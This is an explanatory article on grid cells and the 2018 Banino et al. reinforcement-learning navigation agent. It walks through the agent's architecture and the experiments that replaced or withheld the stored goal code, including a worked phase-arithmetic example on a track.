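# Manipulating the goal code in grid-cell navigation agents

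## What are grid cells, and how could they guide an animal or a machine to a goal?

Grid cells are nerve cells in the mammalian brain. As an animal moves around, each cell fires at regularly spaced spots that form a hexagonal lattice over the ground. Neuroscientists link these cells to how an animal keeps track of where it is, and several have proposed that they also let it work out a straight course to a place it has visited before. Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018), from the AI company DeepMind and University College London, tested that proposal on a simulated agent in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*. Their trained agent saves a pattern of grid-like activity when it reaches a goal and later steers by the saved pattern, the goal code. When they replaced the goal code with a pattern from another place, the agent travelled to that place and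 circled it, although no goal was there.

### Cells for place, direction and distance

In the 1940s, the psychologist Edward Tolman proposed that animals carry a map in their heads, to explain how rats learn mazes. In 1971, John O'Keefe found a possible physical basis for this map by recording from single nerve cells in rats moving freely about a room. Some cells in the hippocampus, a structure that also matters for memory, became active only when the rat was in a certain part of the room. O'Keefe called them place cells, and the Nobel Assembly (2014) awarded him half of the prize in physiology or medicine for the discovery.

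Place cells respond to more than a view. *The mosaic structure of the mammalian cognitive map* (Jeffery, 2024) explains that a place cell keeps firing in the same patch whichever way the rat faces, even if the lighting changes or a landmark disappears. A single active cell does little to identify the rat's position, because the same cell takes part in the maps of many environments. A whole set of active cells corresponds to each position, and the set changes when the rat enters a new room: some cells fall silent, some start firing, and others fire in a different position relative to their neighbours.

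Head-direction cells work as a compass, with each cell firing when the animal faces a particular direction. Indoors, a cell's preferred direction depends on the room rather than on magnetic north. If experimenters rotate a card on the wall of an otherwise symmetrical arena that the rat already knows, the cells' preferred directions rotate with the card. These directions almost always turn together, and the angles between them stay the same from one environment to the next.

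May-Britt Moser and Edvard Moser, who shared the other half of the Nobel prize, discovered grid cells in 2005 in the entorhinal cortex, one of the main sources of input to the hippocampus. In a small enclosure, a place cell typically fires in one or two patches, while a grid cell fires in many round, evenly spaced patches. The activity of a single grid cell is therefore not enough to tell which of its patches the animal is in.

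Other grid cells remove the ambiguity. *Using Grid Cells for Navigation* (Bush, Barry and colleagues, 2015) describes grid cells as falling into groups called modules. The lattices within a module share the same spacing and orientation and differ only by a shift. The spacing increases in steps from one module to the next, from about 25 centimetres to more than three metres in the recordings available at the time. Two positions that produce the same activity in one module will usually produce different activity in another, so the modules together can distinguish positions over a range much larger than any single spacing. The shift between two grid cells in the same module also appears to stay the same when the environment changes, unlike the relation between two place cells.

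### Keeping track without landmarks

An animal moving in the dark can still estimate its position by adding up its own movements, a process called path integration. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Neural Nets Grow Brainlike Navigation Cells* gives the example of someone who takes five steps forward, turns 90 degrees left and walks another fifteen. By keeping count, that person can work out with their eyes shut that the starting point is about sixteen steps away (the square root of 5² + 15²), behind them and slightly to the left.

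The method's weakness is that small errors add up. Peng, Throm and colleagues (2025), in *Grid cells accurately track movement during path integration-based navigation*, trained 17 mice to leave a home base, search an arena for a lever, press it, and return to the base for food. On some trials the arena was completely dark. The longer a mouse searched before finding the lever, the further off its course home tended to be, and this link was stronger in darkness than in light. Ordinarily, sensing the surroundings limits the drift. Touching a wall, for example, corrects errors in the grid cells' activity.

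Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*, use the shifts between grid cells in a module to explain why a brain would track position with lattices. If the animal steps north from any patch where one grid cell is active, the cell whose lattice lies one step further north should become active next, so the same updating rule works everywhere. With place cells the rule would be equally simple, but the brain would need a separate cell for every position. Dorrell and Whittington conclude that researchers dispute why the code has this form but largely agree that grid cells serve path integration.

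### From a position to a course

To find its way to a goal, an animal needs to know its own position and compare it with the goal's. In vector navigation, the animal works out the goal's distance and direction from its current position and heads straight there, even across ground it has never crossed. Bush and colleagues describe this as the inverse of path integration. Path integration combines a known position with a movement to get a new position, while vector navigation starts with two known positions and works out the movement that leads from one to the other.

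Place cells could guide an animal to a goal over short distances. The animal could compare its current pattern of place-cell activity with the pattern it remembers from the goal, and move in whatever direction makes the two more alike. This fails when the goal is further away than the width of the largest firing patches, because the two patterns then have nothing in common and no small movement improves the match. The arrangement of place-cell firing also changes from room to room, so there is no general way to convert a pair of patterns into a distance. Both problems are smaller for grid cells, because their lattices repeat across the whole environment and comparing two grid patterns module by module can in principle give the distance and direction between the places they represent.

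Banino and colleagues set out to test this hypothesis, noting that experimental evidence for it was still lacking at the time. Bush and colleagues had also left open whether vector navigation needs the entorhinal cortex. The hypothesis also assumes that the brain registers both places on the same map, which may not always be true. In the experiment by Peng and colleagues, when the mice turned for home in the dark, many of their grid cells switched from firing according to position in the arena to firing according to distance from the lever box. Peng and colleagues conclude that grid cells estimate position within several local frames of reference rather than working as one global positioning system.

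Several times a second, the activity of grid cells and place cells runs outwards from the animal's position into the space around it, in what is called a theta sweep. Vollan, Gardner and colleagues (2025), in *Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space*, found that in foraging rats the sweeps alternate between left and right and reach about 22 centimetres on average. In the summer of 2026, three independent teams reported that sweeps can also point towards things the animal is seeking. Mesa (2026), in *New findings begin to resolve theta sweep debate*, describes one experiment in which rats crossed a maze of small platforms that the experimenters could raise to block the way. The rats' place-cell sweeps still pointed towards the goal when the rats could not go there.

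These results fit the idea that the brain's map helps to steer an animal towards a goal, but they do not show that the brain compares a stored grid pattern with the current one. In another of the three studies, *Adaptive modulation of theta sweeps in the brain's navigation circuit*, Vollan, Schellenberger and colleagues saw sweeps follow a moving target although the rats had not learned any goal location beforehand, so a stored goal pattern cannot have directed those sweeps.

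### How an artificial network learns to find its way

An artificial neural network consists of simple units, each with a number called its activation. A unit computes its activation from the activations of other units, multiplied by connection strengths called weights. Training changes the weights, which usually stay fixed afterward, while the activations keep changing with the network's input.

In a recurrent network, some of the activations at one time step feed back in at the next, so the network can carry information forward. Path integration requires this because position has to be computed from a running total of movement, not just the speed and turning rate at a single instant. Banino and colleagues used an LSTM (short for "long short-term memory"), a common type of recurrent network whose units have additional machinery for keeping or discarding information.

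In supervised learning, the training data include the correct answers. The training procedure compares the network's output with the correct answer and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. Banino and colleagues used this method to train a recurrent network to path integrate. The network received movement signals and was trained to output the activity that simulated place and head-direction cells would have at the true position. Units with grid-like patterns appeared inside the network, although nobody had specified a lattice.

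In reinforcement learning, an agent (a program that acts in an environment) learns by trying actions rather than by copying correct answers. It sometimes receives a reward, which is a number, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely in similar circumstances. In the mazes that Banino and colleagues used, the agent earned ten points each time it reached the goal and then restarted from a random location. Learning is difficult because a reward may come long after the action that earned it. For example, a good turn at the start of a corridor brings no points until the agent has walked to the end.

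Actor-critic agents deal with this delay by producing two outputs. The actor gives a probability for each available action, and the agent draws its next move from these probabilities. The critic gives a value estimate, which is a prediction of the reward the agent will collect from now on. Suppose the value estimate is 20 points, the agent turns left, and a moment later the estimate is 26, with no reward collected in between. The outcome looks better than predicted, so training makes that left turn more probable in similar circumstances and raises the earlier estimate. (Most versions give distant rewards somewhat less weight than near ones, which changes the arithmetic but not the principle.) The value estimate therefore shapes behaviour during training. Once the agent is trained, the action probabilities alone determine what it does next, although both outputs may draw on the same internal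 activity.

### Changing an activation to see what it does

To intervene on a network's activations, an experimenter changes the values of chosen units while the network runs, without changing its weights, and observes the effect on behaviour. The experimenter can set the units to zero, add something to their values, or replace them with a pattern from another occasion. These units can be outside the part of the agent that selects actions. For example, the experimenter can replace a pattern as it passes from one part of the agent to another.

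A correlation between grid-cell activity and behavior can have more than one explanation. Peng and colleagues found that the direction encoded by the grid cells drifted during the mice's journeys, and that the drift predicted which way a mouse would head for home. The grid cells may have steered the mouse, but a faulty compass signal from elsewhere in the brain could also have affected the grid cells and the mouse's movements separately, producing much the same recordings. Telling these possibilities apart requires changing the grid cells without changing the compass signal. Dorrell and Whittington cite an experiment that comes close. Removing a type of receptor from a region around the hippocampus disrupted grid cells but left other spatially selective cells intact, and the animals became worse at path integration.

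Damage of this kind shows that a behaviour depends on certain cells, but it shows less about what their activity represents, because an animal can get lost for many reasons. Replacing the activity is a more demanding test. If an experimenter puts in the pattern for a particular place, and the agent then goes there rather than to any other place it could have reached, the pattern must carry information about location that the rest of the agent uses. This test is practical in artificial networks, because an experimenter can read every unit exactly and set it to any value.

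If researchers replace a network's activity with a pattern it would never produce by itself, the resulting behaviour may reveal little about how the network normally works. It therefore helps to take the replacement from the network's own activity at another time or place. Results in a machine also may not hold for brains. The neurobiologist Stefan Leutgeb, commenting on the 2018 agent for Quanta Magazine, said that a computational study can show one way navigation could work without proving that animals do it that way.

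### Memory, belief or goal?

An intervention can show that a pattern affects behaviour and still leave it unclear whether to call the pattern a memory, a belief or a goal. A driver returning to her parked car might remember leaving it on the third floor of the garage, believe it is still there, and intend to walk to it. If someone altered one of these in her brain and she walked to the fifth floor instead, an onlooker couldn't tell from her walk whether the change had affected what she remembered, where she believed the car was, or where she wanted to go.

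The goal code could be described as a memory, a belief or a goal, since the agent saved it at the place where the goal was and now uses it to decide where to move. A memory is a stored record of something the agent encountered earlier. A belief represents how things are now, and is mistaken if they are otherwise. A goal is a state of affairs that the agent acts to bring about. If replacing one stored pattern sends the agent somewhere else, has the replacement changed the agent's memory, its belief or its goal?

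## How does the agent store a goal and turn it into a direction?

Whether to call the goal code a memory, a belief or a goal depends partly on how it gets into the agent and what the agent does with it. Banino and colleagues built their "grid cell agent" from three main parts. A vision module estimates position and heading from images, a grid network keeps track of both as the agent moves, and a policy network chooses the actions. The goal code is a copy of activity in the grid network that the policy network receives as an input.

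The simplest test environment was a square arena, 2.5 metres on each side. It imitated the Morris water maze, a tank in which rats search for a platform hidden under the surface. Each episode lasted 5,400 time steps, about 90 seconds, and the agent first had to explore to find an unmarked goal. After each arrival it restarted from a random location while the goal stayed in place, so going straight back earned more reward than searching again. Between episodes, the goal and the arena's only landmark moved, and the floor and walls changed appearance. Because no single destination was right for every episode, training favoured a general method of returning to the goal.

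### From images and movements to a position

The vision module is a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across an image to pick out its features. It uses the agent's view of the arena to predict the activity of a set of simulated place cells and head-direction cells. Banino and colleagues trained it by supervised learning, with the same correct answers they used for the grid network.

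The grid network receives these predictions on only 5% of steps on average, and zeros on the rest. This is meant to resemble an animal that only occasionally gets a useful look at a landmark. The network therefore relies mostly on movement signals, which give the agent's speed in two directions and its rate of turning, with random noise added to the velocities. The occasional visual input corrects drift and helps the network recover after a restart, when the agent jumps to a random location without producing a movement signal.

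Inside the grid network, the inputs go to 128 recurrent units, which feed a layer of 256 linear units. Each linear unit computes only a weighted sum of its inputs. The network uses this layer's output to predict place-cell and head-direction activity. Training silences a random half of the linear layer at every step, a technique called dropout that makes the network less dependent on any one unit. When Banino and colleagues trained a similar network without dropout, the regular lattices did not appear.

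After 15 seconds of movement in the arena, the trained grid network's estimate of the agent's position was off by 12 centimetres on average, compared with 88 for an untrained network. In the linear layer, 21.4% of the units were grid-like. In an earlier version of the network, which had no vision module and a slightly smaller arena, the spacing of the lattices ranged from 28 to 115 centimetres and clustered around 47, 70 and 106 centimetres, much as biological grid cells cluster into modules.

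### Choosing an action

The current code is the activity of the linear layer at the agent's present position. At every step, the policy network receives this code along with the goal code, the last reward, the last action and features that a second convolutional network computes from the current image. This second network has the same design as the one in the vision module but its own weights. The policy network therefore receives visual information about the surroundings that does not pass through the grid network.

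The policy network has 256 recurrent units, which feed both the value estimate and the probabilities of six actions. The actions let the agent turn in small increments and move forwards, backwards or sideways.

Networks of this kind are trained using gradients, which measure how much a small change in each weight would raise or lower the error. In the grid cell agent, no gradients pass between the grid network, the vision module and the part trained by reinforcement learning. If the agent's actions earn less reward than predicted, training changes the policy network and its image features but does not change the grid network. The grid-like units therefore result from training in self-localisation, not from reward.

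Reward could still affect the grid network indirectly. The network's training sequences came from a large store of the agent's experiences, so places where the agent spent more time would supply more of them. But training never adjusted the grid network to make its code easier to use for steering. The pattern at a given spot reflects training to predict position and heading there, whether or not that spot had ever been a goal.

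The simulated place cells kept the same layout in every episode, unlike those of a rat that moves to a new room. The grid network therefore had to represent the same coordinates each time, even though the arena looked different. This gave the policy network a stable code over a training run of a billion time steps. If the relation between patterns and positions had changed with every episode, the agent would have had to work it out again each time before it could use a stored pattern.

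### The rule that writes the goal code

Let g(t) be the current code at step t, and G(t) the goal code. Then G(t) = g(τ), where τ is the step at which the agent most recently reached the goal in the present episode. Until the agent first reaches the goal in that episode, every number in G(t) is zero.

The researchers wrote this rule into the program, so the agent did not learn when to save a pattern or which one to save. The slot for the goal code also existed before training. The policy network learned how to use the slot's contents. Once it has learned this, the agent can handle a new goal without changing its weights, because a single arrival fills the slot. In the arena, Banino and colleagues found that the agent typically went straight back to the goal after finding it once. It averaged 289 points per episode, which at ten points per arrival is nearly 29 visits in 90 seconds.

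The agent overwrites the saved pattern each time it reaches the goal, even when the goal has not moved. The new pattern is only as accurate as the grid network's position estimate at that moment. If the estimate was 12 centimetres off, the goal code corresponds to a place 12 centimetres from the true goal until the next arrival.

Banino and colleagues call the saved pattern a "goal grid code" for brevity, but the rule copies the whole linear layer, and most of its units are not grid-like. In the earlier version of the network, about 10% of the units behaved like head-direction cells and about 9% like border cells, which fire along the edges of an enclosure. The goal code therefore contains information about which way the agent was facing when it arrived and whether it was next to a wall. Arriving at the same spot from opposite sides produces different goal codes, and the policy network has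 to treat them as the same destination to return reliably. The agent still needs the heading information in its current code to convert "the goal is to the north" into a left or right turn.

Only the policy network receives the goal code. The grid network estimates the agent's position from movement and vision, so replacing the goal code does not directly disturb that estimate.

### Positions as remainders

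The policy network now has two patterns, one for the agent's position and one for the goal's. Theorists had worked out before 2018 how a pair of grid patterns could yield a direction. Fiete, Burak and Brookings (2008), in *What Grid Cells Convey about Rat Location*, first consider a straight line, where each module of grid cells gives the remainder after dividing the animal's position by the module's spacing. They call this remainder the phase. With a spacing of 50 centimetres, positions 20, 70 and 120 all have a phase of 20.

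A second spacing removes much of the ambiguity. Suppose one module repeats every 3 steps and another every 4. Starting from zero, the two phases run through (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2), (0, 3) and so on, and don't return to (0, 0) until step 12, so the two modules together distinguish 12 positions. For whole-number spacings, the range is the least common multiple of the spacings, which grows very quickly as modules are added. Five modules with spacings of 13, 15, 16, 17 and 19 can give each of 1,007,760 positions a different set of phases.

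Real cells represent phases imprecisely, which shortens the range. In an example from Fiete and colleagues, three modules have spacings of 6.3, 11.9 and 15.4 centimetres. The exact phases do not repeat for more than 23 metres, but at 108 centimetres they are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 centimetres, which a readout with an error of one centimetre cannot distinguish from zero. Adding modules compensates for this. For 12 modules with spacings between 30 and 74 centimetres, and phases known only to within a fifth of the spacing, Fiete and colleagues calculated a range of about two kilometres at a resolution of six centimetres, which is more than a rat needs for foraging.

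Remainders are also convenient to add and subtract, because nothing has to be carried from one to another. Adding 4 to 97 in decimal notation requires carrying from the units to the tens and then to the hundreds. With divisors 7, 6 and 5, the remainders of 97 are (6, 1, 2). Adding 4 to each and wrapping round where necessary gives (3, 5, 1), the code for 101. Subtraction works the same way, so a network could compare two grid patterns separately in each module and combine the results afterwards.

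### A worked example on a track

For example, an agent with two grid scales, 50 and 70 centimetres, is on a track 250 centimetres long. It is at 100 centimetres and has saved the code for a goal at 170. The last row of the table shows a pattern that an experimenter could put in the goal slot instead.

| Code | Position (cm) | Phase at 50 cm scale | Phase at 70 cm scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current code | 100 | 0 | 30 |
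| Goal code | 170 | 20 | 30 |
| Substituted goal code | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Subtracting the current code from the goal code gives (20, 0). From position 100, the agent can move at most 100 centimetres back or 150 forward. Within those limits, a difference of 20 at the smaller scale fits displacements of -80, -30, +20, +70 and +120. A difference of 0 at the larger scale fits -70, 0, +70 and +140. The only displacement on both lists is +70, so the goal lies 70 centimetres ahead.

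If the goal slot holds the code for position 30 instead, the differences become (30, 0). The smaller scale allows displacements of -70, -20, +30, +80 and +130, and the larger scale allows the same four as before. Only -70 fits both, so the agent turns round and heads for position 30. The agent's own position and the goal's phase in the larger module are unchanged, so changing the goal's phase in the smaller module by 10 centimetres has moved the destination by 140 centimetres.

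The differences alone do not always determine the direction. The two scales together repeat every 350 centimetres, so differences of (0, 10) fit both +150 and -200. An agent at 100 can rule out -200 because the track ends before that, but it must use its absolute position to do so.

Changing the current code can also make the agent turn round. Suppose the goal code correctly represents position 170, but an experimenter replaces the current code with the pattern for position 200, which has phases (0, 60). After wrapping, the phase differences are (20, 40), which correspond to a displacement of -30. The agent would move backwards although the goal was still ahead of it. Fiete and colleagues proposed a similar experiment in rats, to be done once the technology existed. Shifting the phases of a rat's grid cells should change where the rat thinks it is, and if the new phases matched a place where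 it had received shocks, it might freeze.

Bush and colleagues express the calculation as an equation that also copes with imprecise phases. For each module, let s be the spacing, Δ the phase difference as a fraction of a cycle, and n an unknown whole number of complete cycles. The displacement d has to satisfy

d = s × (Δ + n)

in every module, with a separate n for each. In the first case on the track, the differences are 0.4 of a cycle at 50 centimetres and 0 at 70 centimetres. Setting n to 1 in both gives 50 × 1.4 = 70 and 70 × 1 = 70. When the phases are noisy, no choice of whole numbers will make the modules agree exactly, and the best estimate is the displacement that comes closest to satisfying all of them.

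On a flat surface, the same calculation can be done along two axes of the hexagonal lattice. The two results together give a distance and a direction. The direction is relative to the room, and Bush and colleagues point out that the brain would still have to convert it into a movement relative to the animal's body.

### Different mechanisms, same direction

The equation specifies what a network must compute but not how. Bush and colleagues simulated several mechanisms that all produce the correct displacement. In one, an array of "distance cells" encodes the agent's position along an axis, a second array encodes the goal's, and two further cells compare them. On the track, the first array would signal 100 and the second 170. In another, each "vector cell" responds to a particular set of phase differences, so the cell for +70 becomes active whenever the differences are (20, 0), wherever the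 agent is. This mechanism does not explicitly represent either position. It needs fewer cells, but they would have to multiply their inputs, which Bush and colleagues consider less biologically plausible.

Another approach searches for the goal direction instead of computing it by subtraction. Erdem and Hasselmo first published a model of this kind in 2012 and describe it in *A Biologically Inspired Hierarchical Goal Directed Navigation Model* (2014). A simulated animal explores an environment and assigns place cells to locations. To return to one of these locations, it stands still and tests several directions internally. For each direction, simulated head-direction activity drives the grid cells as though the animal were moving in a straight line, only faster, and the grid cells drive the place cells. The animal then sets off in the direction that activated the goal's place cell.

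On the track, a forward search from 100 would find a match with (20, 30) after 70 centimetres, while a backward search would reach the end without finding one. With the substituted goal code (30, 30), the backward search would succeed. Look-ahead and subtraction therefore give the same response to the substitution, so the agent's path alone would not reveal which it used. The time taken might reveal the difference. Bush and colleagues note that a search takes longer when the goal is further away, whereas direct decoding does not.

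Erdem and Hasselmo explain that errors build up along each imagined path in a search, with no visual input to correct them. The gaps between neighbouring paths also widen with distance, so a search can miss a goal that is within range. Their 2014 version of the model adds place cells with larger firing fields, which allow longer searches in the same time.

Recordings from animals offer some support for look-ahead, but not specifically for look-ahead in straight lines. *Cortical dissociation of spatial reference frames during place navigation* suggests that forward planning by grid cells may be related to the sweeps of activity that run ahead of a moving rat. *Neural sampling from cognitive maps enables goal-directed imagination and planning* describes recordings from resting rodents in which the hippocampus produced sequences leading to a known home location. But these sequences were rarely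 straight, and they varied a great deal even between the same two points.

An agent can also use a code to identify a place without calculating a distance from it. Fiete and colleagues distinguish reading the phases as measurements from reading them as a label, just as a street name identifies a street without giving its coordinates. An agent that had learned which way to go for each combination of labels could return to a goal without using geometry. But it would need a lot of experience and could not handle combinations unlike any it had met.

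### Distance and direction inside the policy network

Banino and colleagues tested whether the policy network represents the distance and direction of the goal by trying to predict both from the activity of its units. They used ridge regression, which predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of activations while keeping the weights small to reduce the effect of noise in the data. For direction, they predicted the sine and cosine of the angle, because 359 degrees and 1 degree are almost the same direction but very different numbers, and then averaged the two results.

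The researchers collected 200 episodes for each agent in each environment and looked at the period just after the agent had first reached the goal and restarted elsewhere. They skipped the first eight steps, to give the agent time to work out its new position, and sampled its activity at four points between steps 9 and 21. By then the agent had a goal code but had had little chance to learn a good route by trial and error, so a calculated direction should have been especially useful. They fitted the weights to data from later steps and tested them on this early window, so a good score required the same relation between activity and distance to hold in both periods.

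Banino and colleagues compared the grid cell agent with a place cell agent, whose policy network receives exact place and head-direction codes for the current position and the goal instead of the grid network's patterns. They scored each agent by the correlation, r, between predicted and true values. The table gives the grid cell agent's r minus the place cell agent's, with 95% confidence intervals.

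| Quantity | Open arena | Multi-room maze |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance to goal | 0.17 (0.11 to 0.24) | 0.44 (0.37 to 0.51) |
| Direction of goal relative to the room | 0.22 (0.18 to 0.26) | 0.52 (0.49 to 0.56) |

Both quantities were easier to read from the grid cell agent, and the gap was wider in the maze. The place cell agent had exact information about both positions, so missing information cannot explain its lower scores. The agents differed in the form of their codes and in what each policy network had learned to do with them.

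The maze result is more informative than the open-arena result. In the open arena, an agent that knows where the goal is soon turns towards it, so its heading matches the direction of the goal. A decoder could therefore score well by picking up the agent's heading, and it would score better for the agent that headed for the goal more directly. Walls weaken this match, because the way to the goal often starts in another direction. For the same reason, knowing the straight-line direction is not enough to get through a maze. *Navigating with grid and place cells in cluttered environments* argues that vector navigation has to work together with obstacle avoidance. The grid cell agent's image features could provide part of that avoidance.

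Banino and colleagues also examined whether the agent homed in on the goal less accurately when distance and direction were harder to decode. They report a correlation of 0.22 between decoding error and subsequent accuracy for both quantities, but both confidence intervals are negative (-0.32 to -0.09 for distance and -0.38 to -0.15 for direction). The most likely explanation is a missing minus sign, since -0.22 falls within both intervals and would mean that larger decoding errors went with poorer homing, as the paper concludes. Even so, a correlation of that size accounts for only about 5% of the variation in accuracy, and a third factor could produce it. For example, an error in the grid network's estimate of the agent's position would tend to make both the decoded distance and the agent's course wrong.

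### Why decoding does not identify the calculation

A successful decoder shows that a weighted sum of the network's activity can extract the information. But the experimenters use the correct answers to choose the weights, and the network itself may never combine its units that way. The policy network's activity might therefore encode distance and direction even if neither affects the choice of action.

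The agent may also use distance to estimate value, which should be higher closer to the goal because the next reward will come sooner. In an enlarged version of the maze with doors, Banino and colleagues found that the value estimate approximately followed the straight-line distance to the goal. Since the value estimate and the action probabilities come from the same 256 units, a decoder would find distance in those units even if only the value estimate depended on it. Direction is harder to explain this way, because two places at the same distance on opposite sides of a goal in an open arena should have similar values.

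If the policy network uses both quantities to steer, it could still have obtained them without subtracting phases and combining the remainders. Distance cells, vector cells and look-ahead all produce a displacement that a decoder could find. A network trained for a billion steps in small enclosures with constant coordinates could also have learned an approximate mapping from pairs of patterns to directions that works in those enclosures but follows no general rule. The two codes contain border and head-direction units as well as grid-like ones, and any of these could contribute to this mapping.

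Fiete and colleagues showed that distance is difficult to extract from grid patterns over long ranges, because places far apart can have almost identical phases. With grid spacings of 17, 18 and 19, for example, positions 16 and 5,813 differ by at most two steps in any phase. No single layer of weighted sums can recover distance in general from such a code, so an animal would need a dedicated network. Over short ranges, however, nearby places have similar patterns, and the similarity falls steadily with distance. Fiete and colleagues suggested that rats finding their way home in enclosures about two metres across might therefore manage without a dedicated network. The grid cell agent's arena was only slightly larger, and its recurrent policy network could do more than a single layer can, so good performance there does not require the full arithmetic of remainders.

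Banino and colleagues also replaced the goal code, but this cannot show which mechanism the agent uses, because every mechanism described here would send it to the substituted place. Telling them apart would require intervening inside the policy network. For example, an experimenter could leave both codes unchanged, alter the network's activity so that the decoded distance drops from 70 to 40 centimetres, and see whether the agent slows down or starts circling too early.

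## What happened when the goal code was replaced or withheld?

The contents of the goal slot should determine where the agent ends up, however the policy network calculates a direction from the two codes. Banino and colleagues tested this by putting the pattern for another place into a trained agent's goal slot, and by training a separate agent that never received a goal code. Both experiments used the square arena modelled on the Morris water maze.

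### The water maze and its probe trial

*Morris water maze* (Morris, 2008) describes the apparatus as a circular pool of opaque water, usually 1.5 to 2 metres across, with a platform 10 to 15 centimetres wide just below the surface. A rat starting at the side of the pool cannot see the platform, and no landmark stands next to it, so the rat has to find it using features of the surrounding room. Over repeated trials from different starting points, rats learn to swim to the platform faster and more directly.

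A rat sometimes escapes quickly because it bumps into the platform by chance, so experimenters test its memory with probe trials. They remove the platform and let the rat swim for 60 seconds. A well-trained rat typically swims to the correct quarter of the pool and crosses the platform's old position repeatedly before searching elsewhere.

In the basic version of the task, the platform stays in one place for days. The agent's goal moved only between episodes, so its task is closer to a version called delayed matching-to-place, in which the experimenter moves the platform every day. On the first trial of the day the rat has to search, usually for about a minute, but after finding the platform once, it generally returns much faster on the second.

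In *Spatial memory*, Morris measured how strongly 20 rats preferred the correct place in this version. The analysis compared the time they spent searching in eight circular zones, each 40 centimetres across, one of them centred on the platform's position. A rat with no preference would spend 12.5% of that time in the correct zone. On probe trials 15 seconds after a single successful trial, the rats averaged 36%. After 24 hours they averaged 15.7%, which was not reliably above chance.

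The agent's arena differed from the pool in several ways. The agent earned points instead of escaping from water, and it always started in the central 1.5 metres of the arena rather than at the edge. Buildings visible beyond the walls indicated direction but not distance, and removing them did not affect the agent's score.

### Sending the agent somewhere else

Banino and colleagues took an agent trained in the arena, froze its weights and ran it for 5,400 steps. After the agent had reached the goal six times, they replaced the goal code with the grid network's activity from a random point the agent had visited. The agent went directly to that point and circled there, although there was no goal there.

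The weights were frozen, so the agent could not have learned the new destination through further training. General disruption is also an unlikely explanation, because it would not account for the agent heading straight for the place that the new pattern encoded.

Circling would be much weaker evidence in the substitution experiment if we didn't know where the agent circled and how directly it got there. In *Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Borisyuk (2023) trained agents to find a hidden platform in a simulated water maze and sorted their paths into five types. They counted circling as a non-spatial strategy, along with getting stuck.

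Banino and colleagues compare the agent's behaviour with that of rodents in probe trials. The paths look alike, but the manipulations differ. In a probe trial, experimenters remove the platform and leave the rat's memory alone, so the rat searches where the platform used to be. In the substitution, the researchers changed the stored goal code, so the agent searched a place where the goal had not been in that episode. A closer match to the probe trial would have removed the goal and left the goal code unchanged, but the researchers report no such test.

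The paper concludes that the goal code contains enough information to guide the agent to "an arbitrary location". The experiment supports a slightly narrower claim, because the agent had visited the location. The grid network uses the same coordinates in every episode, so the broader claim could be tested with a code saved in an earlier episode for a spot the agent has not yet visited in the current one. The goal code is also not enough without the rest of the agent. The policy network could not choose a direction without a current code to compare it with.

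### Why the replacement came from the agent's own activity

The substituted goal code was a pattern the grid network had produced, so its activations all reflected the same position and heading. If an experimenter had set some of them to zero or to random values, the result would usually not have corresponded to any place, and the agent might have got lost simply because the input was unfamiliar.

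In a separate experiment, Banino and colleagues silenced part of the goal code. They expected an ordinary agent to fail catastrophically when given an incomplete code, so they trained a special agent with a random 20% of the goal code's units set to zero, changing the selection every 100 training steps. Replacing the goal code required no such preparation, because the goal had moved from episode to episode during training and the policy network had already learned to respond to goal codes from many parts of the arena.

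The intervention was still not entirely natural. The goal stayed in place throughout each training episode, so the goal code never switched to a different location partway through. Banino and colleagues do not report a control to test whether such a swap in itself disturbs the agent. They could have replaced the latest goal code with one saved on an earlier arrival at the same goal, which should have left the agent's destination unchanged. Morris recommends comparable controls in the water maze, such as sham operations and trials with a visible platform, because a treatment can impair a rat's eyesight or motivation rather than its memory.

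### Training an agent without a goal code

In the withholding experiment, Banino and colleagues trained a grid cell agent whose policy network received the current code but not the goal code. They compared it with a baseline agent that received neither code. The baseline used A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), a standard method in which many copies of the agent learn in parallel and update a shared set of weights. The table gives average scores over 100 episodes in the square arena, with ten points for each arrival at the goal.

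| Agent | Code for present position | Goal code | Average score | Arrivals per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid cell agent | From the grid network | Yes | 289 | 28.9 |
| Place cell agent | Exact | Yes | 238 | 23.8 |
| Grid cell agent trained without a goal code | From the grid network | No | 123.22 | 12.3 |
| Baseline (A3C) | None | No | 112.06 | 11.2 |

The full grid cell agent scored about 177 points more than the baseline. Without a goal code, the lead shrank by about 94%, to 11 points. The remaining difference is roughly one extra arrival per episode. It is about a fifth of a standard deviation, so the two agents' scores overlapped heavily across episodes.

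Unsurprisingly, knowing its own position did little for an agent that had no record of where the goal was. It is more surprising that the agent did not learn to make such a record. Its policy network was recurrent and received both the current code and the latest reward, so in principle it could have learned to store the code that was present when a reward arrived. After a billion training steps, it still scored almost the same as the baseline. The ready-made slot evidently supplied a record that was hard for the policy network to learn to make. It is unclear from the scores whether the remaining 12 arrivals came from searching afresh each time or from a rough memory of the goal's position.

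Banino and colleagues liken withholding the goal code to a lesion, meaning damage to part of a brain, but this agent never had a goal code. Its lower score shows how little training achieved without one, rather than what a trained agent would do if the code disappeared. They also conclude that the goal code is critical for vector navigation, but the score does not isolate vector navigation, because withholding the goal's location would hurt any agent that relied on a stored location, however it found its way there. The place cell agent was not expected to calculate vectors as efficiently, and it still scored 238 with its own form of goal code.

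The substitution experiment shows that a new goal code is enough to redirect an agent trained to use one. The withholding experiment used a different agent, trained without a goal code, which lost most of the benefit of having a grid network. Neither experiment shows that an agent trained with a goal code would be unable to return to the goal without it.

A simple experiment could have addressed that question by resetting the slot to zeros after the sixth arrival and observing whether the agent went back to the goal or began to explore. Zeros would have been a familiar input, since the slot contains them at the start of every episode. The published experiments do not include this test.

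### What the published results leave open

The largest gap in the evidence is that the methods describe only one run with a substituted goal code, and the figure shows one path to a substituted location next to several paths to the real goal. Elsewhere in the work, Banino and colleagues averaged scores over 100 episodes and used 200 for decoding. DeepMind's summary of the research, *Navigating with grid-like representations in artificial agents* (Banino, Kumaran and colleagues, 2018), describes the silencing of grid-like units but does not mention the substitution.

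One direct path to a randomly chosen spot is good evidence that the agent can be redirected, because such a path is unlikely to happen by chance, but it does not show how often redirection works. The effect might be weaker, for example, when the substituted place is next to a wall or close to the real goal. A zone analysis like the one for rats could have measured this. A circle 40 centimetres across covers only about 2% of the agent's arena, so a few dozen runs would clearly reveal a preference for the substituted place.

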